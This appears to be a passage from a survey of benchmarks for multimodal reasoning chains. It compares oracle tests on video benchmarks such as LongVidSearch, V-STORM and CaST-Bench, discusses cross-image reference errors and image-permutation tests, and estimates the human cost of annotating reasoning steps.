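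The results so far suggest that models fail more at finding the evidence than at combining it. On VCR-Bench, models had lower F1 scores for perception steps than for reasoning steps, and the human graders of MINERVA's chains gave their lowest marks for timing. But two studies from 2026 that address the question more directly seem to contradict each other.

### Giving an agent the right clips

*LongVidSearch* (Yu, Duan and Zhang, 2026) tested language models on 3,000 questions about 447 videos averaging 26 minutes. Each question requires two, three or four separate clips. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions from detailed captions, and GPT-5 then tried to answer each one with one clip missing. The researchers dropped any question it could still answer, which removed 46% of the questions that reached this stage.

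The models work as agents. They send queries to a search tool, which lists matching clips, and they can then request the caption of any clip. They never receive the video itself, so even a text-only model such as Llama-3-8B can do the task.

Yu and colleagues also ran an oracle test, in which they skipped the search and gave each agent exactly the clips it needed.

| Model | Accuracy when searching | Accuracy with the correct clips |
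|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.0% | 99.97% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o | 19.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.7% | 96.9% |

They conclude that the main bottleneck is planning the search, and that agents have little difficulty once they have the evidence. This is true of these questions, but the design made that result likely. The questions came from captions, and GPT-5 had already removed those whose reasoning it judged broken, so its perfect score partly reflects that filtering. Some questions also need very little combining of evidence. One asks which three cities keep appearing on maps of Italy, and all three relevant clips show those cities.

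The test doesn't distinguish bad planning from a weak search tool. An agent can write a sensible query and still miss a clip because the tool ranks it too low.

Questions that needed more clips were harder. With the published results combined across categories, GPT-5 correctly answered 46% of two-clip questions, 39% of three-clip questions and 32% of four-clip questions. If it had an independent 68% chance of finding each clip, these figures would be 46%, 31% and 21%. The actual drop was smaller, perhaps because finding one clip helps an agent search for the next.

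### What an oracle test can show

Suppose an agent answers 40 of 100 questions correctly when it has to search, and 80 when it receives only the correct clips. Better search could then add at most 40 correct answers. Search can't be the only problem with the 20 questions it still gets wrong. The agent may have misread the clips, lacked some background knowledge or drawn the wrong conclusion.

The gain of 40 probably overstates the loss due to search, because the oracle test also removes the irrelevant clips that an agent reads along the way. Suppose a third run mixes the correct clips with ten irrelevant ones, and the agent answers 65 questions correctly. Then 25 of the 40 extra answers come from having the evidence, and 15 come from not having to pick it out. Those 15 could count as failures of either finding or combining, because the agent had the evidence but didn't use it properly.

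The gain also doesn't show how often the search failed. The agent may have missed clips for some of the 20 questions it never got right, and some of its original 40 correct answers may have been guesses.

Yu and colleagues compare only the first two conditions, so we don't know how much of GPT-5's 58-point gain came from removing distractors. Their oracle test also supplies captions, so the model doesn't have to interpret the visual evidence itself.

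### Building questions from a graph of the video

Jiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) conclude in *V-STORM* that models can often locate the right evidence but fail to combine it. Their benchmark has about 3,300 multiple-choice questions on short and medium-length videos. The models receive frames from the whole video, usually two per second, and must cite times and locations for their reasoning steps.

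The questions come from a scene graph, which is a network that records the objects in a video, their relations and when each relation holds. The process has five steps:

1. One model detects objects in selected frames, and another tracks them through a short segment of the video. If it isn't clear whether two sightings are of the same object, a third model decides.
2. Software builds a graph for each frame. Each node is an object with its attributes, and each edge is a spatial relation, such as "on top of".
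3. The software merges these graphs, first within each segment and then across the video, joining objects from different segments only when the match is confident. An index links each event to the frames that show it.
4. The software picks a path through the graph, and a language model turns it into a question, a chain of reasoning and an answer. The wrong options come from other parts of the same graph.
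5. Another model checks the question and answer against the footage.

For example, a path might record that a woman puts a cup beside a laptop at 0:12 and that a man picks up the same cup at 0:20. The question could be what the man does with the object the woman put down. Each step in the reference chain has a time and a location because it comes from a node or edge that already had them. Eight people checked every question in the benchmark.

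The table compares temporal questions with compositional ones, which require a model to combine several observations. A judge model gives the evidence score by comparing the times and locations a model cites with the annotated ones. The maximum score appears to be 5.

| Model | Temporal accuracy | Temporal evidence score | Compositional accuracy | Compositional evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
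| GPT-5.2 | 79.1% | 3.58 | 41.7% | 3.75 |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 80.9% | 3.97 | 40.4% | 3.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 3.61 | 34.8% | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 80.7% | 3.92 | 32.3% | 4.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 63.7% | 3.07 | 19.9% | 3.14 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, trained on V-STORM | 75.5% | 3.77 | 73.3% | 4.61 |

GPT-5.2's accuracy was 37 points lower on compositional questions, but its evidence score was slightly higher. Jiao and colleagues infer that the models found the evidence but couldn't combine it.

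### Did the models really find the evidence?

An evidence score that stays the same across question types can hide failures to find evidence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of finding each piece of evidence, and that temporal questions need one piece while compositional questions need three. On average, it finds 80% of the evidence for both types, but it finds everything it needs for 80% of the temporal questions and only 51% of the compositional ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Its accuracy could therefore be almost 30 points lower on compositional questions even if it always combined the evidence correctly.

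The two failures that Jiao and colleagues illustrate are also mostly problems with finding the evidence. In one, a model identified the right person but marked the whole body instead of the face. In the other, it located an object at first and then lost track of it.

Models not trained on V-STORM may also score low partly because its questions are unfamiliar to them. In a separate experiment with about 95,000 examples, training Qwen3-VL-2B on answers alone raised its accuracy on complex questions from 22.1% to 70.8%. Adding reasoning chains with times and locations raised it only to 73.2%. If the model had become much better at combining evidence in general, it should have improved on other benchmarks too, but training on V-STORM raised its accuracy on three of them by only 1.0 to 1.5 points. The model probably learned mostly how V-STORM's questions work, such as how precisely to mark a region.

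One result does support the original interpretation. The judge also scored the logic of each reasoning chain, and GPT-5.2's score fell from 3.25 on temporal questions to 2.63 on compositional ones. This evidence is weak because automatic grades on MINERVA were least reliable for logic.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | *LongVidSearch* | *V-STORM* |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 26 minutes on average | Short and medium-length |
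| What the model receives | Captions of clips that it searches for | Frames from the whole video |
| Evidence needed | Two to four clips | A path of linked objects, events and relations |
| Answer format | The model's own words | Multiple choice, with wrong options from the same video |
| Main result | Accuracy rises when the model gets the right clips | Accuracy falls while the evidence score stays level |

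Differences in tasks and tools explain much of the disagreement. *LongVidSearch* makes evidence hard to find, because an agent has to guess which words will bring up a clip from a long video, but easy to combine, because the captions describe the relevant events. *V-STORM* supplies the footage directly, but a model has to keep track of particular objects and relations, and the wrong options also appear in the video.

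Evidence isn't hard to combine just because a question needs several pieces of it. About 39% of the questions in *LongVidSearch* need three or four clips, and models answered nearly all of them correctly when they had those clips.

Only Yu and colleagues changed the evidence and measured the effect on the answers. A similar test on *V-STORM* would give models the correct path through the scene graph. If GPT-5.2 still scored about 42%, it would be failing at combining the evidence, whereas a score close to 100% would mean it had been failing at finding or seeing it.

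### An oracle test on causal questions

*CaST-Bench* tests this with 2,066 causal questions about videos that average only 14 seconds. Its reference chains average 2.36 pieces of evidence, each with a time interval and boxes around the relevant object. One question asks why a woman stopped walking. The chain has to link a child bending down to the woman waiting, although the question doesn't mention the child.

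The researchers compared three conditions: answering directly, writing a reasoning chain first, and receiving the reference chain. Before giving models the reference chains, they used a language model to remove statements that gave away the answer. The last column shows the proportion by which the number of wrong answers fell when a model received the reference chain instead of writing its own.

| Model | Direct answer | Own chain | Reference chain | Reduction in errors |
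|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.0% | 50.3% | 75.6% | 51% |
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 46.3% | 71.9% | 48% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 38.1% | 39.6% | 65.3% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.9% | 41.1% | 59.7% | 32% |

When given perfect evidence, GPT-5 made no errors in *LongVidSearch*, but about half of its errors here remained. So finding the evidence isn't always enough, at least for models from 2025. Some of the remaining errors have causes other than failing to combine the evidence. People scored 91.9%, which suggests that some questions are difficult or ambiguous. Other questions ask what would have happened if something had been different, or what will happen next, and the evidence alone may not be enough to answer them.

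The videos are so short that the reference chain can't help the models much with finding the right moment. It probably helps more by showing which of many objects matter and describing what they do, so part of the gain comes from selection and perception.

*CaST-Bench* also measures how often correct answers come with good evidence. A correct answer is "faithful" if the cited evidence has an average overlap of at least 0.1 with the reference in time and space combined, and "spurious" if none of the cited evidence reaches that threshold. GPT-5 gave faithful answers to 12.7% of the questions and spurious ones to 32.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 7.6% and 42.3%.

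These rates probably understate the quality of the models' evidence, because the models had to write exact box coordinates. A model could find the right child at the right moment and still fail because its box was in the wrong place. Gemini's average overlap was 21.5% for time alone but 2.5% with the boxes included.

### Grading each piece of evidence separately

The streaming benchmark in *Recalling the Past to Answer the Present* separates finding from combining without an oracle test. It has 4,983 questions, with about three pieces of evidence each, and the models see only what happened before the question. For each piece, a judge model checks whether the tested model located the evidence, cited it correctly and gave it the right role in the argument. These are the first three of the benchmark's five stages, and each check applies only to evidence that passed the one before.

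In the knife example, a model that reports both the chicken and the washing but reverses their order would pass the first two checks and fail the third.

Completeness is the share of the required evidence that passes all three checks. If a question requires four pieces of evidence, and a model locates three, cites two of those correctly and gives one of those two the right role, its completeness is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4.

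| Model | Located | Cited correctly, if located | Right role, if cited correctly | Completeness | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.7% | 76.4% | 62.5% | 51.4% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.3% | 77.2% | 64.8% | 53.4% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with EviStream | 72.8% | 77.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 71.0% | 80.1% | 69.8% | 59.5% | 52.1% |

Qwen3-VL-235B missed 29% of the evidence and assigned the wrong role to 30% of the evidence it cited correctly, so it had substantial trouble with both finding and combining evidence. The 30% figure is less certain because it depends on how a judge model assessed the logic.

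The losses also seem to fall on the same questions. The first three percentages for Qwen3-VL-235B multiply to 40%, but its average completeness is 59.5%. This can happen if the model does badly on all three checks for some questions and well on all three for others. For example, a question where it locates nothing might count as zero in every column. The separate columns therefore don't show how much accuracy would improve if developers fixed only one stage.

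EviStream, a memory method from the same paper, gives some idea of how much finding more evidence can help. It compresses each frame so that a model can process the whole stream, whereas the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B received at most 128 frames. With EviStream, the share of evidence the model located rose by 5.5 points, and its answer accuracy rose by 3.3 points.

This benchmark includes only questions that a model could answer correctly from the evidence clips alone, so an oracle test would probably give high scores, as it did in *LongVidSearch*. Yet the tested models often gave evidence the wrong role when they had to pick it out of a full video. This suggests that combining evidence may become much harder when irrelevant material is mixed in, a difficulty that an oracle test removes.

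Accuracy generally fell as questions required more evidence. But those questions also tended to cover longer stretches of video, so the models may have had more trouble retaining the evidence than combining it.

### Right answers from a known plot

If a model learned the story in training, it may not need to find or combine evidence. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-HolmesV2*, wrote 4,000 questions about 784 films and television episodes, which average 43 minutes. They removed questions that a small model could answer from the pictures alone or the subtitles alone, so the remaining questions should require both sight and sound.

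In one example, a detective's account of a death depends on the victim having been startled awake. An early scene of the victim drinking champagne and a much later police report of a high blood alcohol level together undermine that account. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wrong answer. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model had lost track of the early scene, but the wrong answer alone doesn't show whether it missed the champagne or failed to connect it with the report.

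They also scored the evidence that models cited, giving equal weight to its timing and its content. On reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 73.1% correctly and had an evidence score of 35.2 out of 100. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 55.1% correctly but had an evidence score of only 8.5. Qwen3-VL has no audio input, which could explain part of its low score.

Qwen3-VL-235B answered a question about a crime drama correctly, but cited a scene at a body dumping site and the sound of police sirens, neither of which was in the video. Wei and colleagues believe the model recalled the plot from its training data, although they had excluded videos released before 2024 to prevent this. If they are right, the answer can't be used to judge the model's ability to find or combine evidence. Such answers also make search look less important in an oracle test, because the model is already right without the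 evidence.

On the same question, a model built by Wei and colleagues clearly failed to combine the evidence. It correctly reported that a father comforted his son and that someone drank coffee, but it then treated these scenes as cause and effect when they were far apart and unrelated.

### Misreading evidence in plain view

A model can also have the right evidence and misread it. Better search wouldn't fix such an error, and asking the model for more reasoning may not either. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) has 1,106 multiple-choice questions about space and motion, based on clips that average 72 seconds. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 38.0%, compared with 96.4% for people. Prompting models to reason step by step did not meaningfully improve their performance.

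The researchers also tested models on 50 evenly spaced frames and on the complete set of frames that annotators had used to write the questions. Most models did no better with the complete set, and many did worse, even though it contained all the necessary evidence. The complete set also added irrelevant frames, which an oracle test would leave out.

The most common error in *MMSI-Video-Bench* depended on the task. When models had to work out the layout of a scene, it was faulty geometric reasoning. When they had to follow movement, it was failing to pick out motion that was fast, subtle or spread over a long time. On questions about planning and prediction, models often ignored what the video showed.

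## How do reasoning steps confuse one image with another?

A model that answers a question about several images can describe everything it sees accurately and still mix up which image shows what. Suppose a model receives three photographs of a small car park, taken at 8 a.m., noon and 4 p.m. and supplied in that order:

- Image 1 shows a blue van.
- Image 2 shows the same van from behind, next to a white car.
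- Image 3 shows the white car and a red car with its boot open.

The question is how many different vehicles appear, and the answer is three. The model's chain could contain five kinds of cross-image reference error:

| Error | Example | What the images show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong image | "The red car is in image 2" | The red car is in image 3 |
| Moved attribute | "The white car in image 2 has its boot open" | The open boot belongs to the red car in image 3 |
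| Wrong match | "The van in image 2 is not the one in image 1" | It is the same van from another side |
| Wrong order | "The red car arrived before the white car" | The white car was there at noon, the red car only at 4 p.m. |
| Missing image | "Images 1 and 2 show a van and a car, so there are two vehicles" | Image 3 adds a third vehicle |

The wrong match would change the answer to four, and the missing image would change it to two. A model could make any of the other errors and still answer "three", so an outcome score would miss them.

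When a model attributes a detail to the wrong image, the mistake can look like an ordinary perception error. If a model reports a red car in image 2 and there isn't one, it may have mixed up the image labels or invented the car. A grader has to check the other images to tell which. A red car in image 3 suggests a mix-up, while a set with no red car means that the model invented or misread something. Leaving out an image is also hard to spot, because every perception step in the chain can still be true.

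### Why similar wording is not enough

Suppose the reference step is "The red car is in image 3". The false step "The red car is in image 2" shares six of its seven words with the reference, while the true step "The third photo contains a red vehicle" shares only "the" and "red". A matcher that counts shared words would score the false step higher. A matcher that compares overall meaning should handle the paraphrase better, but it could still accept the false step, which differs from the reference by only one digit.

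A judge model can notice a wrong image number only if the reference chain names the image. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge that compares two texts and doesn't see the images. Its benchmark, MMRB, has 4,750 questions with about six images each. The judge's prompt doesn't include a separate check of image numbers, and some reference steps don't contain any. One question asks which of four photographs shows the person most similar to the one in the first photograph. A reference step says only to compare features such as hairstyle and clothing across all the options. A model could attribute a hairstyle to the wrong photograph and still match that step.

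### How common are these errors?

Cheng and colleagues sorted the errors in 282 responses from OpenAI's o1 into six types. About a third were faulty reasoning, about 15% were failures to follow instructions, and about 18% were answers that some annotators would have accepted. The other three types made up roughly a third. Failing to find or correctly read information in the images was a main source of error, while the other two types, including failing to recognise the order of the images, were rare.

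This doesn't show that cross-image reference errors in general are rare. The type that covers finding and reading information doesn't distinguish misreading the right image from using the wrong one. MMRB also leaves out tasks that depend mainly on low-level visual features, where models may most often match the wrong objects.

*CRIT* (Sung, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) splits the evidence between images and accompanying text. One question asks for the colour of the object that symbolises the concept a student is studying. The text says she studies digital autonomy and a laptop symbolises it, and image 1 shows a silver laptop. Sung and colleagues checked 75 wrong answers from GPT-4o by hand and attributed 55% to selecting the wrong image or paragraph, or to looking in the text for information that was in an image, or the reverse. The next most common error was misreading the right image, and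 the least common was reasoning badly from the right evidence.

The 55% comes from only 75 answers, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points. It is also an upper limit on how often GPT-4o chose the wrong image, because the category also includes wrong paragraphs. GPT-4o may also have chosen a wrong image because it misunderstood the text, since a model that thinks the symbol is a hat will look for a hat.

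*OMIBench* (Chen, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a set of Olympiad science problems with several images, attributes 29% of errors to failures to connect information across images, 41% to faulty logic and 13% to visual perception. These three categories cover 83% of the errors.

Chen and colleagues also merged all the images for each problem into one composite image, and the models did consistently better. The composite contains the same information, so they conclude that models have trouble aligning and combining evidence from separate images. Confusion about image labels could explain part of the difference, because a single image has no image numbers to mix up. But the models still had to connect the parts of the composite, and they may process one large image differently from several small ones.

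*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests models on mazes, knots and similar puzzles. It has a separate error type, "multi-image correspondence error", for cases where the model reads the individual images but fails to align the objects, views or states in them. For example, the model might match the wrong points in two views of a maze.

Ge and colleagues don't report how common correspondence errors are by themselves. They are one of four kinds of perception error, which together account for 47.5% of 560 failures on reasoning tasks by Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5-241B. They can also be hard to distinguish from misunderstanding the task. In one puzzle, a model has to rearrange blocks to match a picture of the goal. If it confuses the goal with the current arrangement, the mistake fits both types. Each failure gets only one label, and misunderstanding the task takes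 priority, so the count of correspondence errors may be too low.

Wrong matches seem to be a bigger problem when the images show one place from different positions. *MMSI-Bench* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 multiple-choice questions of this kind. People scored 97% on them and GPT-5 scored 41.9%. A judge model sorted the errors of GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and for all three the largest category was failing to match objects or places across images and reconstruct the scene. In one example, a model doesn't recognise that the same tree appears in both images.

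The judge's labels are only moderately reliable. On a sample, GPT-4o identified the right type of error 53% of the time when given the correct answer, and 78% when also given a human reference chain. By the judge's labels, Qwen2.5-VL-72B reasoned correctly on 21.5% of the questions but answered 30.7% correctly, so at least about three in ten of its right answers came with faulty reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also tried to help models with the matching by placing the images side by side and drawing lines between points that showed the same spot. Accuracy rose slightly for two of the four models tested and fell for the other two. If matching had been the only difficulty, the lines should have helped more, although the models may not have been able to use them.

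How researchers group errors can affect how common wrong matches appear. *SSMNBench* (2026) tests whether models understand people and objects seen from several viewpoints. In a manual audit of three models, including GPT-5.2, mistakes in linking the same person or object across images made up 14.7% of "image-level" errors. A separate group covers failures to combine views, and 67.2% of those failures involved conflicting information from different views. Some of these conflicts could have started with a wrong match.

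### Reordering the images

A permutation test can reveal confusion between images without a reference chain. The researcher changes the order of the images and asks the question again. In a sound chain, the image labels should change to match the new order, and the conclusion should stay the same. If the car park photographs are given in the order 3, 1, 2, the photograph of the red car becomes image 1, so the chain should now place the red car in image 1 and still conclude that there are three vehicles.

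| Image labels after reordering | Conclusion | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Updated | Same | The chain follows the content of the images |
| Not updated | Same | The labels are now false, but the answer doesn't depend on them |
| Updated | Different | The model keeps track of the labels, but the order affects another part of its reasoning |
| Not updated | Different | The model may be relying on position instead of content |

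The test works only if reordering the images doesn't change what the question means. If the question mentions "image 3", the researcher has to change the number, and if it depends on when the photographs were taken, each one needs a visible time. Some answers also change from run to run by chance, so a fair test repeats the original order as a control. A model can pass with a false chain, since one that always mistakes the two views of the van for two different vans will answer "four" in every order.

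Published tests have mostly compared answers rather than reasoning steps. *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models* (2025) shuffled the images for questions where order shouldn't matter. The accuracy of one older model, OpenFlamingo, ranged from 30% to 38% on questions from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception. Such a range can understate the effect of order, because a model that answers 35 of 100 questions correctly in each of two orders may get different questions right each time.

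*Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) also measured whether models focused on the image that contained the answer. Over five shuffles of the images, this measure varied by about 0.7 points on average, while answer accuracy varied by about 4.5 points. The models seem to have found the right image about equally often in any order but used it less consistently. Focusing on an image doesn't guarantee that the model will label it correctly in its chain.

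A model's answer can change even when it hasn't mixed up the images. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), swapping two pictures of books changed a model's answer. Swapping the positions of the image and the question also changed an answer, from "metal" to "plastic", which shows a more general sensitivity to input order.

Judges can be sensitive to order too. Cheng and colleagues asked models to choose between a faulty reasoning chain about several images and a corrected version. GPT-4o-mini chose the corrected chain 85.7% of the time in one order and 10.2% in the other, so it was mostly choosing by position.

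Reordering images can also be used for training. *PeRL* (2025) shuffles the images in its training questions and rewrites the text so that each reference still points to the right image. Checking a model's own chain after reordering would require updating the image labels that the model writes in the same way.

### Making image references checkable

A program can check which image a claim belongs to if it has a record of what each image shows. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSynth*, create such records by generating the images themselves. Their process has four main steps:

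1. Software combines an object, a setting and an activity into a plan, such as a bicycle beside a workbench. A language model expands the plan into a caption, and an image generator draws it.
2. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, records the objects, their locations, their number and their attributes. The plan doesn't count as evidence, because the generator may not have followed it. The model annotates each image eight times, and the software keeps only consistent results.
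3. An image editor makes related images, for example by removing an object, changing its colour or placing it in a new scene. After further checks, the software records what changed or which images show the same object.
4. A program combines these records into questions and answers. If one image has two cups and another has three, it can ask for the total or ask which image has more.

Because the facts are attached to particular images, the program can put the images in any order and work out the correct labels. The records also make it possible to write wrong options that target a specific confusion. If someone removed a cup between the first image and the second, a wrong option could be that someone added one. When Wang and colleagues included reversed descriptions like this in training, accuracy at tracking changes rose from 44.75% to 72.15%.

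The records can still be wrong, because the same model makes all eight annotations and could make the same mistake each time. But the data is good enough to be useful, since training on about 440,000 of these questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on three existing multi-image benchmarks from 53.9% to 71.6%. The training rewarded correct answers and the required format but didn't score the reasoning, so this gain doesn't show that the model's steps refer to the right images.

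A program can check a model's matches between views if the model has to give a location. In *Towards Cross-View Point Correspondence in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a red dot marks a point in one image, and the model must give the coordinates of the same point in another. The program can then measure how far those coordinates are from the correct point.

None of these benchmarks scores the image reference in every step, although some already have much of what such a score would need. The reference chains in *CRIT* record whether each fact comes from the text or from a particular image, but Sung and colleagues score only the final answers. Models can also write chains that suit this kind of scoring. The example chains in *MG-Thinker* (2026) refer to "Image-1" and "Image-2" when comparing them.

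A program with a record of each image could take every perception step that is true of at least one image and check whether the step refers to the right one. If four out of five such steps in a chain refer to the right image, the chain's image-reference score would be 80%. A step that isn't true of any image would count as a perception error instead. Wrong matches would need a separate check because they involve a relation between images, and so would missing images because they leave no step to look up.

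## What does it cost to annotate steps over long videos and many images?

A program can check a model's timestamps or image numbers only if someone has recorded the right ones. For a video, that means watching it, writing the steps, finding when each one happens, and having someone else check the work. Researchers pay for these annotations once, while a judge model costs much less per chain but has to be run again for every model they test.

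*VideoMathQA* (Rasheed, Shaker and colleagues, 2025) reports how long people spent creating its 420 questions and 2,945 steps about mathematics videos, which last from ten seconds to over an hour. For each question, science graduates spent an average of 30 minutes finding a suitable video, 40 minutes writing the question and answer, and an hour writing the steps, or almost nine minutes per step. The whole project took over 920 hours.

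The steps and the question were written by different people, so this stage also checked the questions and led to changes in about 30% of them. Part of the cost of annotating steps therefore goes toward a better answer key, which a benchmark needs even if it scores only answers.

Checking annotations can take longer than writing them. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (Zhang, Chew and colleagues, 2025) lists the hours spent on each stage of building a benchmark of 1,000 clips, all shorter than 65 seconds. Annotators spent 1,169 hours writing 2,338 questions with answers and explanations, or half an hour per question. Two other people then checked each question, which took 1,403 hours in total. Fewer than half of the questions were kept, so writing and checking took about 2.6 hours per question kept. Watching a clip takes only about a minute, so the length of the footage explains little of this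 time.

Annotating reasoning steps is expensive even without video or images. For *STREET* (2023), a text-only reasoning benchmark, annotators spent about 1,467 paid hours on 14,730 steps, or about six minutes per step. They also linked each step to the premises that supported it, and every step went through at least two passes.

### The longest videos

Watching long videos takes a lot of annotators' time. The first version of the benchmark *VRBench* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) has 1,010 videos that average 1.6 hours. The paper doesn't report how long the annotation took, but if one writer and one reviewer each watched every video once at normal speed, the viewing alone would take about 3,270 hours in total.

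This version has 9,468 questions and 30,292 steps with start and end times. Each video has eight to ten questions, so annotators watch only about ten minutes of footage per question. Yu and colleagues later published a smaller version at a conference, with 960 videos, 8,243 questions and 25,106 steps.

People and models shared the work on the first version:

1. Fourteen people rated candidate videos from 1 to 10 for the coherence and richness of their plots, and the team dropped those that scored below 7.
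2. Software divided each video into segments. Models captioned the segments, transcribed the speech and translated it into English.
3. GPT-4o used this text to draft six questions with reasoning steps.
4. Sixty-seven graduate students wrote the final questions and timed steps, with the video, the translated subtitles and GPT-4o's drafts in front of them.
5. Ten reviewers checked every annotation and sent back any that broke the rules. A further audit covered a random 5%.

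To keep writers from relying on the opening scenes, the rules allowed at most four questions per video from the first 15 minutes and required at least one question about events after the 40-minute mark in longer videos.

The timing rules were looser. A step's interval could include up to a minute of unnecessary footage, apparently at each end. A ten-second event could then have a 130-second reference interval, and a model that cited exactly those ten seconds would get a temporal IoU of only 0.08. This tolerance saves annotators a lot of searching but makes the intervals unsuitable for checking brief events.

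Reviewers also rated each chain's quality on four criteria. On one of them, five or more steps counted as excellent and one or two as normal. This encourages padding, although reviewers could merge steps that were too similar.

### What VRBench's process score measures

The judge, DeepSeek-V3, scores each chain out of ten on four criteria. Logical coherence and similarity to the reference chain each count for 40% of the process score, and factual accuracy and clarity for 10% each. Predictions and hypothetical questions have no single correct chain, so the judge ignores similarity and logical coherence counts for 80%. None of the criteria covers timing, so the process score doesn't use the 30,292 intervals.

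In one example, a model has to explain why a crown prince killed an emperor. The judge called the model's reasoning "totally inconsistent with the facts" and gave it 1 for accuracy and 2 for similarity, but 7 for logic and 8 for clarity, so the reasoning scored 4.5 out of 10 overall. On a prediction question, the same marks would give 6.5.

The table shows results for eight of the 28 models, all from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 can't process images, so it received a written summary of each video.

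| Model | Frames per video | Answer accuracy | Process score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | One every two seconds | 85.3% | 67.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | 82.1% | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 64 | 83.3% | 58.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 70.3% | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 128 | 82.5% | 56.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 64 | 84.8% | 47.4 |
| Aria | 8 | 84.1% | 36.5 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 64 | 85.4% | 28.5 |

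Yu and colleagues take the gap between GPT-4o's two scores as a sign that its reasoning is fragile. But the models that could see the video had almost the same accuracy and very different process scores. Some of the difference in process scores probably comes from how much the models wrote. InternVideo2.5, which had the highest accuracy and the lowest process score in the table, also wrote very short reasoning chains on VCR-Bench.

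Aria answered 84.1% of the questions correctly when given one frame about every 12 minutes. It can't have seen most of the moments the annotators marked, so a right answer on this benchmark is poor evidence that a model found them. The prompt for these models also mentions a summary of the video, which may have helped. DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched GPT-4o's process score when given only a summary, which suggests the score depends heavily on telling a coherent story.

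To choose a judge, Yu and colleagues had people mark three models' chains on 300 questions. They then compared the models' win rates against each other under the human marks and under each judge's marks. The rank correlation was 0.90 for GPT-4o, 0.86 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.66 for Qwen2.5-72B. They chose DeepSeek-V3 because GPT-4o cost about ten times as much. The price matters because judging 28 models on every question takes about 265,000 gradings. As with MiRA's averages, agreement on which model does better doesn't mean the marks for single chains are reliable.

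### Correcting drafts about sets of images

For MMRB, the benchmark of questions about several images, GPT-4o drafted three solutions to each question and people corrected them. Cheng and colleagues report that 17 annotators spent about 200 hours on 4,750 questions, but don't say whether that is the total or the time each person worked. If it is the total, each question took about 2.5 minutes on average. If each person worked 200 hours, the total was about 3,400 hours, or 43 minutes per question.

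The benchmark has 68,882 steps, or 14.5 per question. An annotator would have had about ten seconds per step at the faster rate and three minutes at the slower one. Ten seconds is enough to read a step but barely enough to compare it with several images.

The annotators corrected at least one step in 1,198 questions, about 25% of the total. They also found 355 wrong answers in the datasets that the questions came from. These could have changed a model's measured accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points if they had not been fixed. Both counts include only the errors that the annotators noticed, so the drafts may have contained more, especially if the annotators worked at the faster rate.

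Drafting used 25.2 million tokens, or about 5,300 per question. Running the commercial models cost about $1,344, but a full test would cost more because Cheng and colleagues ran the expensive reasoning models on only a fifth of the questions. The judge was Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that they could run on their own hardware.

### Manual, drafted and generated chains

The time annotators spend on each question varies greatly between benchmarks, partly because they do different work. *HumanVBench* (2024), for example, uses models to generate most of its questions about people in videos, and annotators correct the questions and answer options instead of writing reasoning steps.

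| Benchmark | Who did what | Human time per question |
|---|---|---|
| *VideoMathQA* | People wrote the questions and steps | 2.2 hours |
| *Video Thinking Test* | People wrote the questions and explanations | 1.4 hours |
| MMRB | GPT-4o drafted the steps and people corrected them | 2.5 or 43 minutes |
| *HumanVBench* | Models generated most questions and people corrected them | 3 minutes |

The figure for *Video Thinking Test*, about 1.4 hours per question, is the sum of the hours for its stages (6,911) divided by its 5,000 final questions. Zhang and colleagues give a total of 8,227 hours, which would make the figure 1.6 hours per question.

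Writing reasoning chains by hand, as the annotators did for MINERVA, costs the most but records how a person would solve the problem. Annotators can also take ideas from a model and still write the annotations themselves. For *VideoZeroBench* (Meng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote captions and suggested questions. Annotators then watched each video in full and wrote the questions, answers and time intervals. Reviewers rewatched the complete videos in two rounds of checks. The benchmark has only 25.6 hours of footage, but watching it all once to write and twice to review would take about 77 hours.

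Correcting drafts mainly saves annotators writing. The 4,078 steps in VCR-Bench average 27 words, according to Qi and colleagues, so people would have had to write about 110,000 words without Gemini's drafts. Drafts save less time on watching. An annotator checking the claim that nobody else enters a room needs to watch the same footage as someone writing it from scratch.

Structured data can supply the steps and their times together, as V-STORM's scene graphs do. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) uses the scripts of branching stories and can generate questions from each suitable point in them. Once the structure exists, extra questions take little work to produce. But an error in the structure can spread to every question that uses it, and the questions can't cover anything the structure leaves out.

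### How much does a draft influence the annotator?

A draft can anchor an annotator, keeping their judgement closer to the draft than it would otherwise be. The annotator may miss errors, but may also accept a true chain that differs from the one they would have written.

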